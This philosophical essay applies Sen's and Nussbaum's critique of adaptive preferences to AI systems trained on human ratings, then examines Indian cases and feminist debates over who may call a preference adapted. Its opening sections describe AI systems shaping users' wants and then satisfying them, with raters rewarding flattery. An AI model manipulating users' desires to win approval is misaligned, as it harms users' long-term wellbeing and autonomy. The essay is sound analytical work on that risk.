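# Adaptive preferences and the capabilities approach as a guard against AI-shaped desire

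## Why serving people's preferences may not be enough

An adaptive preference is one that a person forms by adjusting to limited or bad circumstances, often without noticing. A woman who grew up where girls did not go to school may sincerely say that she has no wish to learn to read. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum used such cases to argue against the habit in economics of measuring well-being by how far people get what they want. Their alternative, the capability approach, is to assess well-being by what people are able to do and be. Sen drew his evidence from poverty in India, including widows' reports of their own health in Bengal.

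The same worry now applies to artificial intelligence (AI). Chatbots and recommender systems (the software that picks the next video or product to show) respond to their users' wants and also change them. An AI-shaped desire is a want that a person has, or has more strongly, because of an AI system's influence. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, warns that a system can become very effective at satisfying wants it helped to create or strengthen, and concludes that economists should measure value by people's lasting capabilities to flourish. Sen and Nussbaum proposed the same remedy, but did not have AI in mind. Whether it works for AI-shaped desires depends on how developers train AI systems now, and on what it means for a person to fare well.

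### How ratings become the target

Developers usually build a chatbot by training a large neural network to predict the next word in a large body of text, then adjusting it using human judgments. The best-known method of adjustment is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. Developers use many of these choices to train a reward model, a second program that scores answers, and then tune the chatbot to give answers that score higher.

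The scores depend on an assumption about how people choose. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, set out the most common version, in which the probability that a person makes a choice *c* rises with its expected utility:

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

The parameter β measures the chooser's reliability. At zero she picks at random, and as β grows without limit, her chance of picking the best option approaches 100 percent. With β set to 1, the formula implies that a rater comparing two answers will pick one with a one-point lead about 73 percent of the time, and one with a two-point lead about 88 percent of the time. Developers use the formula in reverse, inferring an answer's lead from how often raters picked it. The score therefore reflects whatever influenced the raters, whether accuracy or flattery.

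The procedure does not record whether the answer did the rater any good a month later, or whether she would have wanted it before she started using the system. Denton, Davani and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, report in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) that developers still rely heavily on ratings and pairwise comparisons. "Alignment" means making AI systems act in accordance with human values or intentions, and the "myopia" is the assumption that what users prefer in the moment reliably shows what will benefit them over time. They argue that behaviour which pleases users in the moment can worsen some harms, such as loneliness, that also have other causes.

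### Three theories of wellbeing

Preferences can be a poor guide to what benefits a person only if benefiting her is something other than satisfying them. Philosophers disagree about what wellbeing is. *Well-Being*, Roger Crisp's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, follows a now standard division of theories into three kinds, which the philosopher Derek Parfit popularised in 1984. Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain, so only a person's mental states count. Desire theorists hold that it is getting what one wants. In the economist's version, preference satisfaction, a person is better off to the extent that what she prefers comes about. Objective theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for a person whether or not she wants them.

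Crisp borrows a case from John Rawls in which a brilliant mathematician, fully informed about her options, develops an overriding desire to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Suppose also that the counting bores her and that she would be happiest spending her afternoons watching television. If she went back to mathematics, she would make discoveries and have close colleagues, but she would enjoy it less than television and want it less than counting grass. A hedonist would recommend television, a desire theorist would recommend counting grass, and someone with an objective account of well-being would recommend mathematics.

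The desire theory is the closest of the three to how developers train assistants. Parfit raised a problem for it by imagining a drug that gives you no pleasure but creates a strong desire for another dose every morning. It is free, and you will never run out. If a life goes better the more desires it fulfils, you have reason to start taking the drug, since you would gain and fulfil a strong desire every day. Hardly anyone accepts that conclusion. A desire theorist can answer that desires about your life as a whole take priority, and you would rather not be an addict. But Crisp describes an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood. Offered work as a cook or a gardener, he chooses to stay because he has no idea what the other lives are like. His upbringing narrowed his desire about his life as a whole, which is the kind of desire the theorist's answer relies on.

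The usual next step is to count only the desires a person would have if she knew all the facts. This idea is popular in AI as the advice to give users what they would want on reflection. Crisp objects that if the monk would want to garden only once he was informed, making him a gardener now satisfies none of his desires. Anyone who insists that it would still benefit him has moved to an objective account of well-being and is using informed desires to find out what belongs on the list.

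### Functionings and capabilities

Sen also moved in the objective direction, though he stopped short of a list. In *The Standard of Living* (1985), a pair of Cambridge lectures, he rejected pleasure, desire and choice as measures of how well a person lives. A person can say without contradiction that she still values something but has learnt to be happy without it, so we cannot infer what she values from her happiness. People usually desire a thing because they value it, and saying that they value it because they desire it explains nothing. Choice is an even worse measure, since people choose things for the sake of their country or a great aunt. Sen accepted that desires are evidence of what someone values, but denied that the strength of a desire could determine how well off she is.

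Possessions are no better as a measure of well-being. Sen compared two poor people, one of whom has more money and eats more but is worse nourished because of a faster metabolism and a parasitic disease. The food matters for what a person manages to do and be with it. Sen used the term functionings for the things a person actually does or is, such as being nourished or having friends. A capability is the real freedom to achieve a functioning, whether or not the person uses it.

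Sen's standard illustration is the difference between fasting and starving. Two people may eat equally little and be equally undernourished, so their functioning is the same, but only the one who is fasting could choose to eat. A measure of functionings alone would miss this difference and count a religious fast as a deprivation. "Real" freedom also requires more than a legal right. Ingrid Robeyns and Morten Byskov, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011), give the example of a citizen who has the legal right to vote but lacks the capability because she lives 200 kilometres from the polling station and has no transport. A neighbour who has a car but stays at home on election day has the capability and does not use it.

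The distinction also applies to AI. Two students might both let an assistant write all their essays, though only one of them could still write a good essay herself. If both are pleased with the assistant, their ratings will look the same.

But the capabilities approach does not by itself settle which capabilities matter. Some of its advocates prefer a value-neutral definition, under which the ability to kill is a capability, so someone has to choose among them. Sen largely left that choice open, while Nussbaum drew up a list of ten.

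### The argument, and where critics attack it

The proposal to judge AI in this way can be put in four lines.

1. AI systems influence what the people who use them want.
2. When a system has helped to produce a want, the fact that it satisfies that want is weak evidence that the person has benefited.
3. Capabilities, or the objective goods in a person's life, are part of how well she fares, and we can assess them without relying on those wants.
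4. So we should judge AI systems by what they do to people's capabilities or to the objective goods in their lives.

The appeal of (3) is that it seems to offer a measure of how people fare that does not improve merely because their wants have changed.

Few people deny (1) outright, but some researchers describe the influence in a way that makes it seem harmless. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain, these researchers use models in which a person has fixed underlying preferences and only gradually discovers them. In such a model, a recommender that turns someone into a jazz listener has helped her discover that she liked jazz all along. This must sometimes be right, but as a general account it leaves out the possibility that she would have come to like whatever the system kept playing.

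Committed desire theorists deny (2). They can argue that every want has a cause, and that we do not normally discount a man's love of coffee because his parents drank it. This objection would succeed against the claim that AI-shaped desires are worthless, but (2) is a claim about evidence. An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. A system that creates a want and then fulfils it will have satisfied users whether or not it does them good, so their satisfaction is weak evidence that it does. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues similarly that if alignment means only satisfying expressed preferences, we cannot distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that gains their compliance by shaping their wants. Accepting this does not require an objective account of wellbeing.

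Hedonists can accept the point about evidence but deny (3), because they think friendship or the ability to write matters only so far as it affects how someone feels. Others deny (3) because they distrust lists. They find it élitist to say that something is good for people who neither want nor enjoy it, and they ask who drew up the list. Crisp replies to the second complaint that a list does rest on reflective judgment, but so do hedonism and the desire theory. In response to the first, he mentions a compromise on which the goods are real but benefit a person only when she enjoys or wants them. This position is appealing in most settings, but applying it to AI would defeat much of the proposal's purpose, since a system that changed a person's wants would again be changing her score.

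A last group accepts all three premises but worries about what developers or governments will do with the conclusion. Paternalism is interfering with a person's choice, without her consent, for her own good. A developer can believe that a user would be better off with less chatbot company without being paternalistic, but cutting her off for that reason would be paternalistic. Crisp notes that someone can hold a highly élitist view of wellbeing and still oppose all such interference, so (4) does not justify it. How far a company can act on (4) without interfering is a practical question, which became pressing when OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model from users who were attached to it.

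### Two positions in alignment research

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) compares six things developers might align an AI system with: a person's instructions, her intentions, the preferences her behaviour reveals, the preferences she would have if informed and rational, her interests, and values. Gabriel finds three faults with revealed preferences. People want things that harm them, for instance through ignorance or addiction. They also want to control or hurt others. And their preferences are adaptive, meaning they adjust to circumstances, so a system that learns from the choices of people with few opportunities may act on data that reflects entrenched discrimination. Using informed preferences would remove the errors that come from ignorance, but a fully informed person could still want almost anything, including cruelty.

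Gabriel viewed interests more favorably, understanding them objectively and partly in terms of capabilities. He argued that people disagree less about the core elements of wellbeing than about what is rational, and he proposed as a rough boundary condition that AI should not harm human interests. But he did not accept interests as the whole target. Stealing may be in my interest without my being entitled to steal, and knowing what is good for one person does not settle how a system should weigh her claims against someone else's. He therefore chose values, in the form of moral principles that people who disagree could accept as fair. In the four-line argument, Gabriel supports (3) but only partly supports (4). His point about adaptation also concerns hardship that existed before the AI, while the worry about AI-shaped desire adds that people may adapt to the AI itself.

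Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise what they call the preferentist approach, a cluster of four assumptions: that people roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences; that rational agents, including AI, maximise expected utility; that a system aligned with one person satisfies her preferences; and that a system aligned with many people satisfies their preferences in aggregate. Their main objection is that people construct preferences from values and reasons, sometimes on the spot, and may have no settled ranking where their values are hard to compare. Expected utility theory covers how an agent should satisfy the preferences it has, but not which preferences are worth having.

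Preferences are even harder to serve when they change over time. If a person's preferences shift only because she learns something, a system can aim at what she would want once she knew it. If they shift because she adapts to an oppressive or addictive environment, the later preferences are no better informed, and the system has no obvious target. If it serves whatever she wants at the moment, it may push her wants in bad directions. To prevent this, developers would need to separate legitimate from illegitimate influence, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that there is no obvious way to do so. If developers try to weigh her past, present and future selves, they must also decide how much each should count.

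They propose to drop preferences as the target and hold each system to the standards that suit its social role. They argue in part that developers already do this without describing it that way. Developers mostly ask the people who compare answers which one is more helpful or more truthful, not which one they want for themselves, and use the choices as data about those criteria. This fairly corrects the claim that today's assistants aim at preferences, though it applies less well where a company also trains on its users' reactions. For a general-purpose assistant, the relevant standard is the ideal of a good assistant, who does not presume to know what a person wants, helps her make an informed decision when the options are hard to compare, and leaves her values room to change without manipulating them. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, uses a hospital example to show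 why roles matter. Nurses may train to focus on holistic care and on speaking up for the patient, and physicians on accurate diagnosis and treatment, so a system that pooled the preferences of both would blur the difference.

This is a real alternative to (4), and it doesn't need a list of goods. But unlike (4), it assesses the assistant's conduct, and an assistant could meet every role standard while the people who use it gradually lose abilities they would need without it. It also doesn't fully avoid the problem of adaptation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to negotiate the standards, but by then many of those people may have taken their idea of a good assistant from the ones they already use.

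## Widows in Bengal and a brick worker in Kerala: the original diagnosis

In 1944, a year after the Great Bengal Famine, the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health surveyed people living around Singur, near Calcutta. Lal and Seal (1949) published the results in *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*. Decades later, Sen singled out a comparison of how widows and widowers had rated their own health. According to Sen's figures, as cited in Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development*, 45.6 percent of the widowers described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", against 2.5 percent of the widows. No widow chose "indifferent", which Sen considered the more subjective of the two labels.

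Taken literally, these answers mean that widowers were eighteen times as likely to be in poor health. Sen did not believe this, because widows in India were especially likely to go without enough food and medical care. He concluded that people who quietly accept deprivation express less dissatisfaction with it, so measuring welfare by their dissatisfaction understates what they lack. Nussbaum adds that the widowers may have overstated their poor health, since men who had always had someone to look after them may have become unusually discontented once their wives died.

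We cannot tell from these ratings how ill anyone was. Sen inferred the widows' poor health from what he knew about widows in general, and doctors would have had to examine the people who gave the ratings to confirm it. Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap (2017), in *Morbidity in India since 1944*, point out that researchers have not yet established a dependable link between what people report about their health and what clinicians find. Dreze and Srinivasan, in *Widowhood And Poverty In Rural India*, also found no evidence in national data on household spending that widows were more common in poor households, although the result is sensitive to how much money people save by living together. But data on household spending do not show who in the household gets the food, and Sen was worried about the unequal division of food and medical care within families.

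Some explanations involve no adaptation. A widow might have known she was ill but thought it improper to complain to an interviewer. A relative might have answered for her, which still happens in Indian health surveys. The widows may have been younger than the widowers, since girls often married much older men. And because the survey recorded a single moment, it cannot show that any particular woman's standards had fallen.

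A rating of one's own health is also a judgment, not a want. Treating the Singur ratings as evidence of adaptive preferences requires assuming that a woman who does not think she is ill will not want treatment. That is plausible, but the ratings do not establish it.

### Reported and observed illness

Sen returned to the subject in a short 2002 editorial for the British Medical Journal, which compared reported illness with independent measures. Kerala, in the south, had the highest literacy and the longest life expectancy of any Indian state, but people there also reported far more illness than people elsewhere in India. Bihar had low life expectancy, poor schools and clinics, and the lowest rate of reported illness. If reports were a reliable guide to health, the longest-lived people in India would also be the sickest. Sen argued that people with more education and better medical services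 can more easily recognise an illness, while people without them may think a treatable condition is natural. He added that Americans report even more illness than people in Kerala, disease by disease.

The contrast persisted in Indian national surveys from 1953 to 2014, in which Srinivasan and colleagues found reported illness well above the national average in Kerala and well below it in Bihar. Part of Kerala's excess is probably real, though, because people who live longer have more time to develop chronic diseases. In Dilip's (2002) study of Kerala, which Srinivasan and colleagues review, people over 60 had about four times the odds of younger adults of reporting an ailment. Dilip also found that people in the highest-spending group were 41 percent more likely to report an illness than people in the lowest. He suspected that easier access to care could create artificial differences between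 groups, which is close to Sen's point.

Comparisons between individuals fit Sen's account less well. Subramanian and colleagues (2009), whose work Srinivasan and colleagues summarise, tested this on national surveys from 1995 to 2004. If deprivation stopped people from noticing illness, those with the least schooling should have reported the least of it. Instead, people with no formal education were about two and a half times as likely as those with post-secondary education to report having been sick in the previous fifteen days. Srinivasan and colleagues found a difference in the same direction in the 2014 survey. This counts against the simple claim that people complain less the worse off they are, though poor people may report more illness than graduates and still overlook much of what they have.

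### How wants shrink

Sen's general argument depends only on the claim that deprived people sometimes ask for less because they are deprived. In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, Sen (1987) explained why this can make sense from the person's point of view. If a deprived woman thinks change is impossible, taking pleasure in "small mercies" and wanting only what seems feasible will save her from constant disappointment. Her deprivation then barely affects a measure of happiness or fulfilled desire, but she is still underfed and overworked.

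Sen also argued that resignation can make deprivation worse. He treated the household as a bargaining problem, in which members all gain by cooperating but have conflicting interests over how to divide the gains. A woman who gives little weight to her own well-being will tend to get a worse share, and a worse one still if the family does not see her cooking and childcare as a contribution. Some scholars had observed that rural Indian women often answer questions about their own welfare by talking about the family's, and inferred that the idea of personal welfare did not apply to them. Sen replied that the women's outlook is the kind that keeps an unequal division in place.

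Some of Sen's evidence for the inequality did not depend on women's opinions of their own health. Europe and North America at the time had about 106 women for every 100 men. India had 93, although Kerala had 103. Sen calculated that if India had had the average African ratio of 102, about 30 million more women would have been alive there.

The social theorist Jon Elster had described a more specific mechanism in 1983, using the fable of the fox and the grapes. As Ingrid Robeyns explains in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, the fox finds that the grapes he wants hang too high, tells himself that they are sour, and stops wanting them. This change is an unconscious reaction to the discomfort of wanting what he cannot have.

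Unlike the fox, some people change their preferences knowingly. Someone who injures her hand and can no longer play the piano may set out to care less about performing and more about teaching. Elster calls this character planning, and he counts the resulting preference as autonomous because she has reflected on it and chosen it. Learning also changes what people want, but through experience, and the change is hard to undo. Someone who has learnt to read rarely goes back to thinking that reading is pointless. Adapted wants, by contrast, tend to reverse when circumstances do, as with a person who prefers city life in the city and country life in the country. Elster also does not count desires that someone else deliberately induces as adaptive, so it is unclear whether AI-made wants can qualify.

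Elster's definition describes only how a want came about, not whether the person is better or worse off for it. Nussbaum thinks this makes it too broad. She gave up her childhood wish to be the best opera singer in the world, and short people who dream of professional basketball usually drop the idea. People in these cases stop wanting what they can't have, as the fox does with the grapes, but the change is mostly healthy. Elster was interested in cases such as feudalism, where people did not aspire to political equality. According to Nussbaum, that adjustment is bad because people have a right to political equality, but not to leading opera roles. So we need some view about which goods matter before we can tell a harmful adaptation from a sensible one.

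The definition is too narrow in another respect. The fox once wanted the grapes, but many women in Sen's cases had never wanted what they lacked, because they grew up without it or others told them it was not for them.

### Nussbaum's cases

Jayamma worked at a brick kiln in Kerala. The kiln paid women less than men for heavier work and denied them any chance of promotion. Her husband spent his earnings on himself, while she supported the children and did all the housework. She was quick to defend her bodily integrity, but she did not protest the pay or the division of money at home, because she thought this was how things were and would remain.

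Nussbaum says that if we rely on existing preferences, we must conclude that the wage structure should stay as it is because Jayamma has accepted it. I think a preference theorist can resist this, since Jayamma would presumably have taken higher pay if offered it. Not complaining about something is different from preferring it, and silence is reasonable when a complaint would achieve nothing. Jayamma seems to have lacked a sense that the kiln and her husband were wronging her. A measure of her preferences could capture the money she went without, but not the injustice.

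Vasanti stayed for years with a husband who beat her. She always thought the abuse was bad, but she believed wives had to put up with it. She was also terrified about how she would survive if she left. A system that inferred her preferences from her behaviour would have concluded that she wanted the marriage, when she only preferred it to destitution. She eventually left, and a loan from SEWA, an organisation of self-employed women, helped change her life. She now helps other women report violence to the police.

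In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum met severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable supply of clean water. Before a government programme arrived, they apparently did not think of themselves as malnourished or their conditions as unhealthy, since they had known nothing else. The programme taught them about health and encouraged them to expect more. They began to wash more often and protect their food from flies, and they petitioned the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor.

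I think this is Nussbaum's best case, because the programme initially harmed the women by a measure of satisfaction but helped them at once by a capability standard. It made them much more discontented before anyone had given them better water, but they could now protect their own health better and press officials for what they still lacked. My one reservation about the evidence is that Nussbaum learnt how the women used to feel from what they said afterwards, when they had reason to see their earlier selves as mistaken.

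A sceptic will say that the programme merely replaced one set of conditioned wants with another. Nussbaum replies with Elster's contrast between adaptation and learning. Women who have become literate, or have learnt to resist domestic violence, do not want to go back, so their new preferences look learnt. Some women do return to traditional lives, but she says they rarely campaign to take the choice away from everyone else. She describes Hamida Khala, a Muslim woman in Pakistan who regretted giving up the veil but vehemently opposed a proposal to make it compulsory. This evidence is useful but not conclusive, because people who acquire an addiction or a taste for luxury may not want to go back either. Nussbaum needs a prior view about what is good to say that those changes are worse.

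Acting on the capability standard restricted these women's freedom very little. The programme in Andhra Pradesh taught and persuaded, and anyone could have ignored it. An equal-pay rule at the kiln would have constrained the owner, not Jayamma. Forcing Vasanti to leave her husband would have been paternalistic, but lending her money gave her a choice she had lacked. Nussbaum generalises this by making capability the political goal, so a state must make schooling and health care available but may not force adults to use them.

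But an option may do little for someone who has already learnt not to want it. Elster had suggested that if a person is free both to do something and not to do it, necessity cannot have shaped her desire to do it. Yet Robeyns cites work by Tania Burchardt on British people born in 1970, which found that past deprivation strongly influenced whether those able to stay in full-time education at sixteen chose to do so. Clark, in *Adaptation, Poverty and Well-Being*, warns that adaptation has serious implications for the capability approach too.

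### The argument against preference-based welfare

Suppose a woman wants ten things and has four of them. If we measure her welfare by the share she has, she scores 40 percent. She then gives up on five of the things she lacks and stops wanting them. She still has the same four things but now wants only five, so her score rises to 80 percent. Economists usually work with rankings instead of shares, but they face a related problem. If she no longer prefers having a clinic nearby to not having one, then building a clinic does nothing for her by their measure.

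The argument that Sen and Nussbaum draw from such cases goes roughly as follows.

1. Long deprivation can make a person stop wanting what she lacks, or prevent her from ever wanting it.
2. She is then still as hungry, ill or insecure as before.
3. But her preferences are better satisfied than those of an equally deprived person who still wants more.
4. So if welfare were only preference satisfaction, she would be better off than that person and have less need of help.
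5. She does not have less need of help, so welfare is not only preference satisfaction.

The Indian cases give some support to the first premise. Hardly anyone will dispute the next two, so the argument depends mainly on the claim that her need is no smaller. A preference theorist can point out that resignation spares her some frustration. Sen agrees, but he denies that it reduces her claim to food. He thinks being unable to get the nourishment you need matters in itself, whether or not you mind.

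The preference theorist's better response is that hunger frustrates other wants the woman still has, such as having the strength to work or seeing her children grow up. That probably covers most real cases, but it implies that hunger would matter less if someone extinguished those wants too. Nussbaum considers this possibility and says that even if we could reliably adapt people to a very low standard of living, this would not settle what is good or right.

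Two further claims are easily confused here. The evidence claim is that a person's adapted preferences are an unreliable sign of how well she is doing. The value claim is that satisfying an adapted preference does her less good than satisfying an ordinary one. If the Singur survey supports either, it supports the evidence claim, since a widow's statement that she is well may be poor evidence about her health. The survey has no bearing on whether getting what she wants benefits her. A widow might have few things to look forward to besides tea with a neighbour, and she might want many other things if her life had been different. The tea may still do her as much good as it would do anyone else, and the problem is how many other things she lacks.

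Sen's argument does not depend on the value claim. He says that a woman's deprivation remains real after she has stopped minding it, which does not make her pleasures any less valuable than they seem. Nussbaum comes closer to the value claim when she says that a habitual preference not to have literacy or equal political rights should not count when people choose basic political principles. But she is talking about what a state should guarantee. Once the guarantee is in place, she would protect a woman's decision not to use it, even if the decision is based on a mistake.

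The distinction matters because the value claim could easily do harm. Poor people have had more to adapt to, so discounting adapted wants would tend to give their wishes less weight than those of the rich. It would also give great power to whichever outsider decides whose preferences are adapted. The evidence claim only implies that we should check what people say they want against other information, such as mortality and nutrition, and this is enough to support the case against relying on AI users' satisfaction.

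### Would informed preferences solve the problem?

Preference theorists can reply that informed preferences would correct the error, though they differ over how much correction to allow. The economist Christopher Bliss accepts that people in a poor country may not realise how unhealthy they are, while an expert does. Nussbaum compares his correction to giving someone glasses, since it improves her view of her situation without replacing her own standards. John Harsanyi goes further, defining a person's "true" preferences as those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible, and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice.

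This reply covers much of the evidence. A doctor could have told the widows of Singur what was wrong with them, and the women in Andhra Pradesh wanted clean water once they understood what dirty water was doing to them. Jayamma's case is harder, because she presumably knew what the men at the kiln earned and how heavy her own work was, and it is not obvious which missing fact would have made her object.

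Harsanyi could say that she was not in the right state of mind. Nussbaum agrees, and thinks the same of Vasanti, who was living in fear, but asks what the right state of mind would include. If it requires freedom from intimidation and hierarchy and a sense of one's own equal worth, then Harsanyi has built a view about what is good for people into a theory that was supposed to derive the good from their preferences. Nussbaum's example is the videos that SEWA members made of women like themselves taking on new kinds of work, which gave the women who watched them the confidence to try. Violent pornography can also change what women expect for themselves. We call the videos' effect a correction and the pornography's effect a corruption because we already value self-respect and economic independence. A purely formal account of good reasoning does not seem able to separate them.

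Richard Brandt tried to avoid this by defining rational desires as those that would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", a long process of reflecting on the facts without evaluative language or outside pressure. He thought it would remove aversions that people acquire only from their culture, such as a dislike of marrying someone of another race. Nussbaum objects that many people acquire their hatred of cruelty and their concern for the poor in the same way. If the therapy removes everything that depends on a moral upbringing, it removes those too, and if it spares them, it is not neutral about values.

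I find this objection convincing against Brandt but only partly convincing against Harsanyi. Fear makes people reason badly, so a preference theorist can require calm, just as she requires sobriety, without saying anything about equality. But a belief in one's own equal worth goes beyond clear thinking. If Jayamma calmly considered all the facts and still accepted the lower wage, Harsanyi would have to say either that the arrangement was fine for her or that she was mistaken about value. Some preference theorists would accept the first answer, and I do not think Nussbaum has shown that they contradict themselves. She has shown that they cannot guarantee the conclusions about women's equality that most of them want to reach.

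Nussbaum still treats what people want when they are informed and free from intimidation as evidence about which capabilities belong on her list, and as part of the justification for it. Earlier versions of the list gave little attention to property, partly because she associated property rights with libertarian arguments against redistribution. In India she found that women attached great importance to equal inheritance and to the chance to own land in their own names. She decided that her thinking about property had been muddled and gave it a much more prominent place on the list.

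## Seclusion in a Delhi community: who may call a preference adapted

The brick worker and the beaten wife whom Nussbaum describes both put up with arrangements that outsiders would call unjust. An outsider who says that their preferences had adapted needs to know what they wanted, and the philosopher Uma Narayan thinks that Western feminists too often imagine what women want instead of finding out. Narayan's *Minds of Their Own* (2002) discusses the women of Delhi's Pirzada families, which look after the shrine of the Sufi saint Nizamuddin Auliya. The women live in purdah, secluded from men outside the family, and when they go out they wear a burqa, which covers the body and face.

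The women have many complaints about seclusion. The burqa makes them giddy and faint in hot weather. They cannot see properly and trip into drains, and some joke that they look like water buffaloes. They also know that purdah has limited their schooling, shopping and visits to relatives, and has left them ignorant of much that goes on around them. They call themselves "frogs in a well", the phrase Patricia Jeffery used as the title of her study of the community.

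But they have reasons to keep it. For many the burqa is part of who they are, and going without it would bother them more than the heat does. A woman in a hurry can put it on over the clothes she wears for housework. She can also tell her husband that she is going to the bazaar, go to the cinema with a friend, and pass him in the street unrecognised. The women also care about their reputations and their family elders' approval.

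Narayan says that the women who gave these answers bargain with patriarchy, some from a much stronger position than others, and do not choose freely. She uses their complaints to argue against seeing such a woman as a "dupe of patriarchy", who endorses every part of the practice because the values around her have shaped her completely. The cinema trips are her evidence against the opposite picture, a "prisoner of patriarchy" who veils only because someone forces her.

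On her account, Pirzada women choose between bundles. Suppose a woman can either veil and keep her standing in the family, or go unveiled and lose it. If she veils, her choice shows only that she prefers the first bundle to the second. She might most like to go unveiled and keep her standing, which nobody offers her, so an observer who infers that she prefers veiling to not veiling may be wrong.

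Under a preference standard, the verdict therefore depends on which preferences we count. If we count only her choices, seclusion suits her. If we also count how she would rank the bundles she cannot have, seclusion deprives her of schooling, freedom of movement and some comfort. A capability standard leads to the second verdict more directly, and would do so even for a neighbour who had no complaints.

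Narayan would widen the women's options through education, paid work and legal protection. This would restrict only relatives who want to keep them at home. She opposes banning the veil because police would have to enforce the ban, which she finds hard to see as less patriarchal than forcing women to veil. She asks Western readers to imagine police chasing women who wear make-up and manhandling them while they scrub their faces. To rule out such policies, she uses a deliberately minimal test of autonomy. The state should respect a choice if a normal adult made it without serious cognitive or emotional impairment and without outright coercion from others. A choice made under heavy family pressure can still pass. The test only limits what the state may do, so a woman's choice can pass it and still leave her badly off.

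### Diagnosis from a distance

Jaggar (2005), in *Saving Amina*, objects to how Western philosophers use the idea of adaptive preferences. Nussbaum and Susan Okin, another liberal feminist, recognise that women in poor countries criticise their own traditions. But according to Jaggar, they raise the possibility of adaptation only when such a woman disagrees with them, which encourages readers to dismiss her view without considering it. Jaggar, who grew up in the British class system, still thinks it indisputable that a culture can teach people to accept their place in it.

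Applying the diagnosis of adapted preference selectively would be a flaw even if every diagnosis were right. An examiner who re-marks only the papers that contradict his opinion will find some real mistakes but miss those in the papers that agree with him, so his opinion will look better supported than it is. A woman who rejects purdah also formed her preferences in particular circumstances, and an honest inquiry would examine her reasons too.

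Narayan (2019), in *Sisterhood and "Doing Good"*, argues that privilege distorts preferences too. Feminist and anti-racist writing often describes how privilege warps people's expectations and sense of entitlement, yet Narayan finds philosophers applying the label "adaptive" only to the oppressed. A defender could answer that the label is meant to identify people who need help, and that the inflated wants of the privileged mostly harm others. That is a fair reason for the narrow label, but not for treating the privileged as neutral judges. Nussbaum's suspicion that the widowers of Singur overstated their illness shows that the idea can apply to the privileged as well as the oppressed.

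Distance also makes it easier to do harm. In 2002 an Islamic court in the Nigerian state of Katsina sentenced Amina Lawal, a divorced woman who had had a baby, to death by stoning. An electronic petition to save her collected more than five million signatures. Ayesha Imam and Sindi Medar-Gould, two Nigerian campaigners whose organisations supported Lawal, then asked people to stop. The petition wrongly claimed that the execution was imminent, and they feared the protests would inflame local opinion. In another case, as Narayan recounts, a state governor had illegally brought forward the flogging of an unmarried teenager and boasted of resisting "letters from infidels". Nigerian groups had meanwhile used Islamic law to win seven or eight appeals like Lawal's in three years.

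Jaggar thinks a focus on culture also hides other causes of the women's poverty. When she wrote, the United States and the European Union were spending $350 billion a year on farm subsidies, six times what they spent on aid, and the food they exported undercut small farmers, many of them women. She grants that local tradition seems to be the only explanation for why girls get less food than boys in the same family. But she wants philosophers in rich countries to begin with their own governments' part in the problem.

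### Khader's definition

The philosopher Serene Khader accepts much of this criticism but thinks the concept is worth keeping. She set out her own version in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), which a reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes chapter by chapter. She defines a preference as inappropriately adaptive if it meets three conditions.

1. It is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing.
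2. She formed it in conditions that do not favour basic flourishing.
3. We believe that she might change it if she examined its value and lived in better conditions.

"Flourishing" here means faring well by an objective account of wellbeing, and "basic" limits that account to a vague minimum that Khader thinks people in very different cultures could share. The first condition excludes harmless adjustments such as Nussbaum giving up on the opera. The third is partly a prediction about the woman's own judgment, so she can prove the diagnosis wrong. Unlike Elster, Khader does not require the preference to be irrational or unconscious. She also does not say that bad conditions caused it, because she does not want to portray the woman as their passive product. Without a requirement about causes, the definition also seems to cover harmful wants that have little to do with deprivation, such as a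 poor woman's taste for cigarettes.

Other feminists say the problem is that the woman lacks autonomy, some because she has absorbed norms that rank her below men, others because nobody can be autonomous without decent social conditions. Khader objects, in *What Should Feminists Want from a Conception of Autonomy?*, that in moral philosophy we defer to people's decisions about their own lives because autonomy makes those decisions theirs. If oppression removes autonomy by definition, the people with the least power lose their claim to deference, and others have little reason to ask why they chose as they did. Khader also compares a girl who has learnt that women should not earn money with a boy who has learnt that he must. Something is wrong with the girl's belief, but both children went through ordinary socialisation, so it is strange to say that only the boy is autonomous.

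The choice of concept has practical effects. Some girls leave school because of violence there, or because marriage offers more security than a diploma. A programme to raise their aspirations will miss the cause, and one that punishes early leavers may shut them out of small loans they need. Khader (2009) had already argued that treating adaptive preferences as non-autonomous picks out the wrong preferences and gives public institutions poor guidance.

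The reviewer thinks Khader draws a conclusion about what autonomy is from premises about what it would be decent or useful to say. It may be wrong to tell people to abandon their culture, but that does not show that they adopted it autonomously. The criticism seems right, and some adapted preferences may well be non-autonomous. But Khader's definition needs only the claim that we can recognise a harmful adaptation without first deciding how autonomous the person is.

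Khader calls her approach deliberative perfectionism. Perfectionism is the view that public institutions may promote a conception of the good life. Khader's conception starts out too vague for an aid worker to apply alone, so the worker and the women concerned have to decide together what flourishing would require where they live. Their conversation should catch several common errors. The worker may mistake a choice among bad options for what a woman would want if she had good ones, as an observer might with the Pirzada women. The worker may also treat flourishing as a single quantity and miss that a woman has given up one good to protect another. Khader's example is a woman who risks HIV infection rather than anger the husband she depends on for income and physical safety. Or the worker may mistake an unfamiliar way of living well for a failure to live well, as people do when they doubt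 someone with a disability who says their life is good.

Khader's *Transnational Feminisms, Nonideal Theory, and "Other" Women's Power* (2017) explains how that last error can happen. Someone from a place where most people eat rice may call for a right to rice when the underlying ideal is adequate nutrition. The local detail seems like part of the ideal until someone from elsewhere points out the difference.

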